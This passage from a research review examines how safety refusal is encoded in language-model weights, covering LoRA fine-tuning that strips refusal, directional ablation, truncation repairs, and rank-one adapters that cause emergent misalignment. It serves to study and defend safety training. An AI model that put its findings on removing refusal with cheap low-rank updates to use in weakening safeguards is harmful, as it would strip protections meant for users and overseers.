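| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths accuracy | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Llama-2 7B, maths accuracy | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

(A language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The maths rows use the maths update and the harmfulness rows use the harmful one.)

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful changes equally, and are simply the directions in which the model is most sensitive to change. The Qwen figures fit this well. The top quarter produced 43% of the full gain in maths and 46% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with about 20% of each for the random quarter. The pattern is less even in Llama-2 7B, the model Wei and colleagues studied. There, the top quarter produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared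 with 10% for the random quarter, but 40% of the gain in maths, compared with 30%. The maths shares are rough because the scores span only 0.10 and have two decimal places, but the results don't rule out some link to safety in that model.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the top directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, so removing those directions did not isolate the harmful part of the update.

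Another test compared the dominant directions of the updates. The base-to-chat update adds refusal and the harmful update removes it, so a safety subspace should appear as an overlap between those two. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but that pair was not the closest in any model. The maths and harmful updates overlapped more. This could partly be because both runs started from the same weights and used similar settings, but that doesn't explain why the safety update overlapped most with the maths update when the researchers did the safety training themselves.

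They then compared the activation subspaces of maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The subspaces of the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with that of the maths prompts.

This last test can miss a refusal direction. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and harmless ones produce (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each group spans the whole plane, so the subspaces overlap completely, yet the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Something similar happens in Llama-2 7B. Wei and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads, and about half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy.

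### Breaking refusal and being devoted to refusal

A part of a model can be necessary for refusal without being devoted to it. Deleting that part will break refusal, and probably something else as well. Wei and colleagues' refusal rates are evidence that a part is necessary for refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues looked instead for a part devoted to safety. They accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but reject the stronger claim that some stable subspace encodes only safety.

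Wei and colleagues largely agree with Ponkshe and colleagues about the directions most active during refusals, since deleting the top safety rank ruined ordinary accuracy too. They could disagree only about what remains after subtracting the directions used in ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't make that subtraction, so their experiments don't test what remains. Wei and colleagues did, and accuracy held on six tests, but this doesn't show that the deleted ranks affect only safety. For instance, they didn't test on TruthfulQA, where all 13 models ablated by Arditi and colleagues scored lower.

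Even necessity has limits. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest of Llama-2 7B on harmless instructions, which is often enough to weaken refusal. With 100 training examples and 67% of the weights frozen, the refusal rate fell to 11%, compared with 6% when nothing was frozen. Freezing helped more with only 10 examples, where it kept the refusal rate at 77% instead of 47%. The original model may need those weights in order to refuse, but fine-tuning can get round them without changing them. (They ran this test only on individual weights, because freezing ranks is much harder.)

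It is also doubtful that the method finds one definite region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real safety region should be the same whichever harmful requests are used to find it. They applied Wei and colleagues' scores for individual weights to ten sets of requests in each of four models. Of the weights that at least one set picked out, 28% to 72% appeared in all ten. After they removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, this fell to 15% to 37%. This is still far more overlap than chance would give, but the weights supposedly specific to safety were the least stable. They did not test whether deleting each of the ten regions has the same effect on refusal.

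The size of the region also depends on the method. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a set of weights in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal reduced refusal about as well as the original method, which removed some 2,600 times as many. They report an overlap of only 0.02% between the two sets. But as a share of all the weights in either set, the overlap couldn't exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained the whole of the smaller one. Unless they used another measure, the figure doesn't show that the two sets lie in different places. The difference in size does show that percentages like 3% reflect the search method more than how much of the model refusal depends on.

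*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that safety is spread across many directions and ranks. A small deletion could still break refusal if refusal depends on every one of them.

Some evidence does point towards separation. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained low-rank adapters to make chat models refuse more reliably. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than 2%. The updates were largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights. Ponkshe and colleagues instead compared updates with one another. Both findings can hold, because a safety update can be largely perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights and still share directions with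 a maths update.

Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced a model's capacity to write harmful answers by zeroing about 0.001% of its weights or less. The reduction held even when they prevented the model from refusing, and ordinary abilities suffered only limited damage. The ability to write harmful text was easier to separate from ordinary abilities in chat models than in their base versions. The researchers found that this ability depends on largely different weights from refusal, but the results suggest that safety training can make some behaviours easier to isolate than Ponkshe and colleagues' results would imply.

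## Fine-tuned adapters of low rank and of rank one

Directional ablation can remove refusal with a rank-one change to each writing matrix, but that change is calculated from a formula rather than learned. Fine-tuning low-rank adapters tests whether training can also find a low-rank update that removes refusal.

### Removing refusal at low rank

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed early on that low-rank adapters could make the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat refuse almost no harmful requests. They trained the adapters on a budget of under $200. The adapted 70B model refused 5 of 520 requests on a public benchmark, where the original models almost always refused. On the researchers' own benchmark, refusals fell from 744 of 783 (95%) to 5 (0.6%). A person read all of the adapted model's answers to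 this second benchmark, so the figure doesn't rest on phrase matching alone.

The effect extended to copyright, a category the training data did not cover. The adapted model refused only about 12 of 103 questions in that category. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by one percentage point each.

Lermen and colleagues withheld the adapted models, the training data and the exact method. They did not compare ranks, but they suggested that developers might one day be able to guarantee that a model withstands LoRA fine-tuning "up to a certain rank". Such a guarantee would be much more useful if removing refusal required a high-rank update than if a rank-one update were enough.

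Later experiments found that rank 16 is sufficient, but they do not show that it is necessary. Arditi and colleagues used a rank-16 adapter for harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B. Lee and colleagues used the same rank on six chat models, whose refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 91–100% to 0–6%.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained rank-eight adapters for a Llama 3.2 chat model with 3 billion parameters. Paul took pairs of answers that people had ranked by harmlessness and reversed the ranking, so that training favoured the worse answer. Models with the resulting adapters complied with an average of 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for adapters trained on the answers people preferred. Reversing rankings of helpfulness instead gave 15.3%, so most of the rise came from what the model learned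 rather than from further training itself. The effect is far smaller than in the rank-16 experiments, but the lower rank may not be the reason, because Paul's adapters also covered only the query and value matrices and the training method was different.

Paul also built some effectively rank-one adapters directly from differences in activations, without training. They made the model repeat itself meaninglessly at every strength tested, and the classifier labelled much of this output unsafe. These adapters therefore provide no evidence that rank one is enough to remove refusal.

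*SaLoRA* (2025) compared fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-chat-7B at different ranks, but with a linear classifier instead of a refusal test. The classifier had learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original model's activations, and its accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer on the fine-tuned versions. The distinction may have survived fine-tuning, because Lee and colleagues found a similar drop in fine-tuned models where a classifier of this kind still scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. All the scores had shifted, so the original cut-off no longer fell between the two groups, and accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 cases. A drop in such a classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the rank needed to stop a model from refusing.

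The evidence for rank-one adapters is limited. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which is mainly about finding prompts that bypass refusal, reports that a trained rank-one adapter weakens refusal in Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. The refusal rate on HarmBench fell as the researchers increased the adapter's strength. However, they did not compare rank one with other ranks, and some of the training requests also came from HarmBench, so the training and test requests may overlap.

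No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained adapters at several ranks, including rank one, and measured how much refusal each removes. Ablating a single direction is a rank-one update to each matrix it changes. If ablation removes refusal in a model but a rank-one adapter trained on the same matrices does not, this would show only that training did not find an update that works.

### Rank-one adapters and broad misalignment

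The best-studied rank-one adapters cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as distinct from a loss of refusal, and notes that it occurs across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-one adapter. It credits that finding to two papers from overlapping groups: *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), and *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025).

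A single rank-one adapter is attractive to study because, whatever the input, it can only add a multiple of its one column, B, to the output of the matrix it modifies.

Adapters of higher rank have no such unique column. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains why: one can mix the columns and undo the mixing in the rows without changing the update. At rank two, for example,

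b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ = (b₁ + b₂)a₁ + b₂(a₂ − a₁)

Both sides are the same matrix, but the column paired with a₁ is b₁ on the left and b₁ + b₂ on the right, so that column has no definite meaning. At rank one, only the column's scale and sign can vary.

A well-defined column can still be hard to interpret. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a rank-one adapter on each of 448 matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered most of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning. Individual adapter directions were about as interpretable as individual neurons. Some matched a single recognisable concept, but a direction that has to represent everything a fine-tuning run changed will usually mix several.

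Turner and colleagues followed the column B through training and linked a sudden rotation in it to the onset of misalignment. They measured rotation as the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v and v₋ − v, where v is the column at a given step, v₋ is the column five steps earlier and v₊ is the column five steps later. The cosine is −1 when the column moves in a straight line, 0 when it turns at a right angle and +1 when it reverses direction.

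Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a single rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave many more misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, which confirms the main behavioural result. The measure of rotation jumped at around step 200 and had many peaks in later rounds of training, but the jump did not match the rise in misalignment. As written, the paper compares the rank-one adapter's rotation with misalignment in a separate rank-32 run, which weakens the comparison. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* cites work by Isayama and colleagues (2026), who saw the same rotation when training on harmless data, which suggests that the rotation isn't specific to misalignment.

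Evidence for the direction itself is stronger. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned in different ways converge on similar directions for misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether such a direction transfers between models. They measured the average difference between a Qwen2.5 model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then added this direction to the activations of a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with random directions.

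The direction does transfer, but it gives only weak control over misalignment. Removing a model's own misalignment direction only cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, a much smaller effect than ablating the refusal direction usually has on refusal. Steering a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held in three training runs. Training can evidently produce the behaviour through some other mechanism.

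None of this is evidence about removing refusal. Rao and colleagues also gave their models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. They concluded that emergent misalignment mostly consists of harmful answers to harmless questions and leaves responses to harmful questions largely unchanged. A rank-one adapter can therefore make a model broadly misaligned while leaving most of its refusals in place.

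### Installing refusal at rank one

The clearest comparison of ranks comes from an experiment that adds refusal to models instead of removing it. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Such models are often less safe than the models they were built from. The fine-tuning data paired harmful requests with refusals, and the researchers either changed every weight or trained a LoRA adapter.

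Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. In most layers of the 14B model, the weight updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, compared with about 1,000 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise. The updates were therefore far from rank one but much more concentrated than noise.

LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and mostly preserved their reasoning. In the 14B model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank of adapters on the feed-forward matrices and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each rank reached during training. Rank one gave the best combinations on AIME, a mathematics competition, and close to the best on GPQA, a set of science questions. The ordering of the ranks is less certain than the finding that rank one is enough, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. The safety score came from a classifier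 that judges whether an answer is safe, so it isn't strictly a refusal rate.

On AIME and GPQA, the 14B model with rank-one adapters on only the feed-forward up matrix in 16 of its 48 layers matched the version with adapters on that matrix in every layer. It was slightly worse at coding. Adapting only the down matrices, which write to the residual stream, gave noticeably worse results. Training can therefore install refusal through the up matrices, which directional ablation never edits.

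In these models, a rank-one update to each matrix must also be enough to remove the added refusal, since subtracting the adapter restores the original weights. This may not be true of an ordinary chat model, whose developer may have trained in refusal through a full-rank update along with many other behaviours.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a mathematical model of why full fine-tuning changes so much. A single matrix has already learned an old task, which stands for reasoning, and now learns a new one, which stands for refusal. The correct answers to each task depend on a separate set of input directions, and the two sets are perpendicular. The inputs for the new task also contain faint noise along the old task's directions. This noise is irrelevant to the right answer, so unrestricted training eventually reduces the matrix's response to it to zero, and this erases the old task. If Θ_old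 and Θ_new are the matrices that solve the two tasks, the final update is

ΔW = Θ_new − Θ_old

The rank of this update is at least the rank of the old task, even when the new task is simple, so most of the update can be damage.

An adapter with just enough rank for the new task has none left over for erasing the old one. With too little rank, it can't learn the new task properly. If C is the error from answering zero every time, r is the adapter's rank and s_new is the stable rank of Θ_new, then

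error on the new task ≥ C(1 − r/s_new)

In the experiments, a rank-one adapter made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did. If refusal had needed a change with a stable rank of 40, a rank-one adapter would have left at least 97.5% of the error. So, as far as the mathematical model applies, most of the directions in the full update were unnecessary for refusal.

Surplus rank can also increase error on the old task. Under some further assumptions, this error is at most about C times the number of surplus ranks, divided by the stable rank of Θ_old. With seven surplus ranks, the bound is about 45% of C if that stable rank is 15.5 and 6% if it is 118.5. A poorly chosen rank should therefore damage a complex old skill less than a simple one.

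The evidence for this last prediction is mixed. LoRA did not balance safety and ability well in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special training in reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning and so is easier to damage. But Mou and colleagues used LoRA successfully on ordinary chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found that rank made only a slight difference, in the opposite direction. Very small ranks did somewhat more damage to general abilities, and very large ones weakened the gain in safety. Model size or the choice of ability tests could explain the disagreement. Mou and colleagues' singular-value analysis started at rank four, so it can't confirm the result at rank one.

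### The rank allowed and the rank used

Whether training uses all of an adapter's rank depends partly on what is measured. Mou and colleagues trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse more reliably. In each case, the number of non-negligible singular values equalled the allowed rank, even though the model's behaviour hardly depended on the rank.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what adapters add to a model's activations. The adapters were trained on tasks unrelated to refusal. The researchers recorded the vector that the adapter added at one layer at 40 token positions, half of them in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar and half in a training example. Nearly every pair of vectors pointed in almost the same or almost opposite directions.

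The two findings are compatible, because singular values describe how a matrix treats every possible input, and real text supplies only some of them. Take an update with two equal singular values:

ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 3u₂v₂ᵀ

Suppose an adapter's update is 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 3u₂v₂ᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ are orthonormal, as are v₁ and v₂. Its rank and stable rank are both 2. If every input extends 10 units along v₁ and at most 1 unit either way along v₂, the output is 30 units along u₁ and at most 3 either way along u₂. Any two outputs then lie within about 11 degrees of each other, so the update adds nearly the same vector every time. An adapter can thus use its full rank while its outputs lie almost entirely along one direction.

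An update does not seem to need a particular spread across directions to remove refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues' rank-16 adapters removed refusal both when a few directions dominated the update and when training spread it over nearly all 16.

Removing the limit on rank can change what the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using low-rank adapters and, separately, full fine-tuning. The adapted model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned one 0.3%. The model's average activations shifted towards the misalignment direction at rank one (cosine +0.17) and away from it under full fine-tuning (cosine −0.10). No adapter rank produced this reversal, so full fine-tuning is not simply equivalent to using an adapter of very high rank.

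These effects are small. A cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the squared length of the shift lies along the misalignment direction. Some of the results come from a single training run, and the two methods used different learning rates. The contrast also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made models from the same family give misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. Even so, the experiment gives a reason not to use a low-rank adapter as a substitute for full fine-tuning.

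Even when a low-rank update is enough to remove refusal, unrestricted training may still produce a higher-rank one. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 14B model, training on the same refusal data produced a rank-one update when the adapter was limited to rank one, and updates with stable ranks of 40 to 100 when all weights could change. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalize extra directions, so it won't necessarily find the lowest-rank update that works. To find which parts of a harmful fine-tuning update remove refusal, researchers have to split the update into its singular directions and delete them selectively.

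## The singular directions of a harmful fine-tuning update

Lee and colleagues made the most direct measurements of what harmful fine-tuning does to the weights. They reasoned that if a few directions in ΔW cause the loss of refusal, deleting them should restore refusal.

The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for six chat models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, using three random seeds for each combination. The deletion experiment used four of the models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (a different chat model built on the same base), OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Training was short, and the adapters covered only the four attention matrices in each layer.

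An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase near the start and the text was reasonably predictable under the original model. The second condition stops most gibberish from counting as a refusal, which matters when an edit might break the model.

### Deleting the largest directions

The method, called truncation, starts by splitting the update to each matrix into its singular directions. A rank-16 adapter gives at most 16 of them. The researchers deleted the largest one, two or four and kept the rest. After deleting two, the remaining update is

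ΔW_rest = σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + σ₄u₄v₄ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

They then added ΔW_rest to the original weights and tested the model on harmful requests. If the model still refuses, the remaining 14 directions are not enough to remove refusal.

| Model | Largest one deleted | Largest two deleted | Largest four deleted | Random two deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98% | 76–100% | 94–98% | 0–14% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–6% |
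| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |

(Refusal rates on 50 harmful requests. The ranges cover every seed and number of examples for which fine-tuning had removed refusal.)

In three of the four models, deleting one direction from each matrix was enough to restore most or all refusals. The other 15 directions had little effect on refusal by themselves. Llama-3.1-8B was less consistent and needed at least two deletions per matrix in some runs.

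Across 12 runs on three of the models, deleting two directions raised the average refusal rate from 1% to 94% on the main set of harmful requests, and from under 1% to about 81% on two others. The repaired models were not simply refusing everything, since they refused 0.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the originals.

Truncation shows that the largest directions are necessary for a particular update to remove refusal, but not that they are sufficient. To test sufficiency, one would keep only the largest two directions and check whether the model still complied.

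The repair also deletes more than "two directions" might suggest. Llama-3.1-8B has 128 attention matrices of the kinds the adapters covered, and the repair deletes two rank-one pieces from each. That makes 256 pieces, each with its own row and column vectors. Only 32 of the matrices write to the residual stream. The others determine which positions each attention head attends to and what information it collects from them.

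### Whether size explains the repair

The random deletions are a weak control because they probably removed much less of the update than truncation did. In similar runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest two directions held about 69% of an update's squared size. Two directions picked at random from the same 16 would hold 2/16 on average, or 12.5%. Refusal might have returned because truncation made the update much smaller. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for the amount removed.

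Another of their experiments makes this explanation unlikely. They shrank the updates to Llama-3.1-8B uniformly, keeping every direction but leaving at most 17% of the original length. In short, attention-only runs, refusal recovered to between 28% and 70%. Truncation leaves much more of the update in place. If the largest two directions hold 69% of the squared size, the remainder has

√(1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.56

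of the original length. So the truncated update was more than three times as long as the shrunken one, yet it suppressed refusal less.

Projecting the update onto a random subspace left 42–46% of its length, somewhat less than truncation leaves, but refusal recovered to only 2–22%. Although these comparisons combine separate experiments that used different samples of test prompts, the differences are large. The largest directions evidently do more to remove refusal than their size alone explains.

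### Where the repair weakens

Truncation restored less of Llama-3.1-8B's refusal behaviour when fine-tuning changed more matrices and ran longer. Relative repair is the refusal rate after truncation divided by the original model's rate. After short, attention-only training on 100 examples, deleting two directions gave a relative repair of 0.99. With adapters on all seven large matrices in each layer, it gave 0.74, and longer training on all seven lowered this to 0.35.

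The update became more concentrated as training continued, which should have made truncation more effective. The table below gives averages over three seeds. The length left after truncation is calculated from the two preceding columns, and is approximate because those columns are averages over many matrices.

| Passes over the training data | Length of update | Squared size in largest two directions | Length left after truncation | Refusal after truncation |
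|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50.4% | 0.14 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.323 | 54.8% | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59.0% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.614 | 60.1% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.697 | 60.5% | 0.44 | 34% |

This probably happened because the whole update grew faster than the part in its two largest directions. After one pass, the whole update had a length of 0.20, which was enough to remove refusal. After eight passes, the part outside the two largest directions was more than twice as long. Size can't be the only factor, given the shrinking experiment, but longer training seems to have put enough of the harmful change into the smaller directions for them to suppress most refusals on their own.

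The number of directions responsible for losing refusal can therefore vary with the length of the fine-tuning run, even on the same model. One or two per matrix can be essential in a short run, but in a longer run the remaining directions can cause much of the same loss without them. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack designed to defeat this repair did so completely.

### How concentrated the updates are

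Lee and colleagues summarised how evenly an update is spread with the participation ratio:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + σ₃⁴ + …)

If all the singular values are equal, the participation ratio is the number of directions. If one is much larger than the rest, the ratio is close to 1. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the ratio is 121/83, or about 1.5, compared with a stable rank of about 1.2.

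For a rank-16 adapter, the participation ratio can range from 1 to 16. An update spread evenly across all 16 directions would have a ratio of 16, with 12.5% of its squared size in the largest two. In Llama-3.1-8B, short attention-only training on harmful examples gave ratios of 3.4 to 3.5. When training covered all seven matrices, the average ratio fell from 6.2 after one pass to 4.6 after eight.

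Harmful and harmless updates are both highly concentrated. Attention-only adapters of the same kind trained on ordinary instructions had a participation ratio of 3.6 to 4.0, and their largest two directions held 65–67% of the squared size, compared with 69% for harmful training. The harmful updates were slightly more concentrated, but their singular values would be hard to distinguish from those of harmless updates.

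The singular values don't predict whether truncation will work, either. In 11 of the 14 failed repairs, the participation ratio was between 30% and 37% of the adapter's rank, well within the range for 75 adapters trained on harmless data.

They also trained on sets of 100 examples that mixed harmful and ordinary ones. With 5% harmful examples, one or two directions per matrix had to be deleted to restore at least 80% of the original refusal rate. With 35%, two had to be deleted, or four in one run. The participation ratio stayed between about 3.5 and 3.9 throughout, so it could not be used to predict how many directions to delete.

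The size of a singular direction is also an imperfect guide to what it does in other kinds of fine-tuned model. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three models that developers had trained to forget particular topics. They monitored the largest singular directions of the updates and detected between 36% and 95% of the queries about those topics, depending on the model.

Truncation can also delete useful learning. After just enough deletions to repair the models trained on mixtures, the models kept an average of 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers to ordinary instructions, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched those references. The loss is small by the first measure, but the second suggests that the largest directions also held much of the ordinary training. This fits the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that harmful and useful updates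 share leading directions, although they removed directions taken from the model's original safety training rather than the largest directions of the fine-tuning update.

### Concentration without a rank limit

The adapter caps the update at 16 directions per matrix, so these measurements can't establish how widely training would spread the update without that cap. Lee and colleagues also removed refusal by full fine-tuning in their experiments on protecting particular layers, but they tested truncation only on adapters.

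Updates without such a limit can be much less concentrated. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports on full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model to carry out multi-step travel procedures. On average, the largest 128 directions in each matrix captured only 42.5% of the update's squared size. That task is quite different from removing refusal, so the figure is weak evidence of how concentrated a harmful update would be. Still, one can't assume that two directions would dominate a harmful update from full fine-tuning.

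There is some evidence of concentration without an adapter. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the gradient for a refusal, which is the weight change that one small training step would make to make that refusal more likely. In four chat models, the 10 largest of the thousands of directions each matrix allows held 75–90% of the gradient's squared size. However, each matrix's gradient is a sum of one rank-one piece per token, so a short example can't produce a high-rank gradient. A completed fine-tuning run also adds up many such steps, which need not use the same directions.

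Another approach is to reverse a harmful update and use part of it as a repair. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on harmful answers, changed the sign of the resulting updates, and kept only the part along the main directions in which the original model's matrices produce output during refusals. Wei and colleagues used the same kind of directions in their deletions.

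Another version of Llama-3.1-8B had been fine-tuned to classify news articles on data that included harmful examples. Adding only the part of the reversed harmful update along the refusal-related directions raised this model's refusal rate on one test from 4% to 100%, while classification accuracy barely changed, from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds the complete reversed update raised refusal to only 51% and cut accuracy to 69%. This suggests that much of a harmful update has little to do with refusal.

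Zhou and colleagues chose the number of directions to keep for each matrix by measuring how much information the directions contained. Refusal improved gradually as they kept more, and approached its original level only when they kept over 80% by that measure, so the method does not show that only a few directions matter.

### The share along the refusal direction

A harmful update could be concentrated in a few directions and still have almost nothing in common with directional ablation, which changes a weight matrix's output only along the refusal direction r̂. Lee and colleagues found that the component of their updates along r̂ was 2.1 to 2.5 times the component along a random vector.

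A random direction's share of an update's squared size averages only 1/4,096 in a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so the alignment may be less substantial than it sounds. The paper doesn't specify whether the ratio compares lengths or squared lengths, so the table shows both calculations.

| What the ratio compares | Share along r̂ at 2.1 times random | Share along r̂ at 2.5 times random |
|---|---|---|
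| Squared lengths | 2.1/4,096 = 0.05% | 2.5/4,096 = 0.06% |
| Lengths | 2.1²/4,096 = 0.11% | 2.5²/4,096 = 0.15% |

On either reading, more than 99.8% of the update's squared size is perpendicular to the refusal direction, whereas the ablation update lies entirely along it. In a wider residual stream, the same ratio would mean an even smaller share along the refusal direction.

Papers often report this alignment as a cosine instead, which makes the random level look larger. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives the expected absolute cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in 5,120 dimensions as about 0.011. The square of a cosine is a share of squared length, so a cosine of 0.04, well above the random level, corresponds to a share of only 0.16%.

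The same paper compares the refusal direction with the output vectors of individual neurons in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The average absolute cosine was 0.012, barely above the random level, but of 30,000 neurons linked to the model's remarks about being tested, 111 were strongly aligned with the refusal direction. Similarly, a few matrices in a harmful update might write strongly along r̂ even if the average alignment across matrices is low.

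The share along r̂ also doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to a small component, or any change in how matrices read from the stream. A random vector may not be the best baseline either, because chat models use some directions much more than others, and any fine-tuning might write more along those. Measuring how much a harmless update writes along r̂ would show whether the factor of 2.1 to 2.5 is related to removing refusal.

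Training on refusals can produce gradients that align much more closely with the refusal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the leading direction of these gradient updates had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction at one layer, which corresponds to roughly 31% of its squared length. This measures individual gradients rather than a finished weight update, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures above. But it shows that two refusal-related directions can overlap far more than the harmful updates overlap with r̂.

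### Putting one direction back

Lee and colleagues also tested whether restoring the refusal direction would repair a fine-tuned model. They added the original model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned model's residual stream, trying several layer ranges and strengths. The best result on Llama-3.1-8B was a refusal rate of 37%, compared with 92% for the original model.

Adding the estimated refusal direction back to Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning could not fully restore refusal. A poor estimate of the direction is unlikely to be the reason, because ablating the estimated directions in the original models cut refusal from 92–99% to 2–6%, while ablating a random direction had no effect.

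On Qwen2.5-14B, one version of the repair brought the refusal rate on harmful requests to 98%, close to the original model's 99%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none. Adding the direction made the model refuse far too often without restoring its ability to tell which requests to refuse.

Restoring the original model's entire residual stream at one layer worked much better. The researchers then tested whether a single direction could account for the recovery. For each layer, they collected the differences between the two models' activations on the test prompts in a matrix D and found its largest singular direction, u₁. This direction accounts for the most difference on those prompts, and it may not be the refusal direction.

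They restored either the part of the difference along u₁ or everything except that part:

D = u₁u₁ᵀD + (D − u₁u₁ᵀD)

| Fine-tuned model | Layer tested | Whole difference restored | Only the part along u₁ | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short attention-only training | Earlier | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short attention-only training | Later | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longer training on all seven matrices | Earlier | 90% | 35% | 28% |
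| Llama-3.1-8B, longer training on all seven matrices | Later | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Only one reported | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Earlier | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Later | 100% | 100% | 0% |

(Refusal rates on 40 harmful requests.)

One direction accounted for nearly all of the recovery on OLMo-2-13B, but for little of it on Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. After short training on Llama-3.1-8B, neither part restored much refusal by itself, but the two together restored almost all of it. The change in that model's activations evidently involved at least two directions that had to be restored together.

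A single direction other than u₁ might still work better. The direction u₁ accounts for the most difference between the models, but that difference may have more to do with the style of the answers than with refusal. This could explain the later-layer result for Llama-3.1-8B after longer training, where restoring everything except u₁ brought back 68% of refusals. The table covers only four fine-tuned models and 40 requests, so the contrast with OLMo-2-13B may not hold for other training runs.

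The results for short training on Llama-3.1-8B can be reconciled with those from truncation, where deleting two directions per matrix restored most refusals, because the deleted directions can differ between matrices. The residual stream adds up the effects of all the changes, and later layers transform the result, so an update with one or two important directions in each matrix can shift activations along many directions. Directional ablation avoids this by using the same output direction in every matrix it edits.

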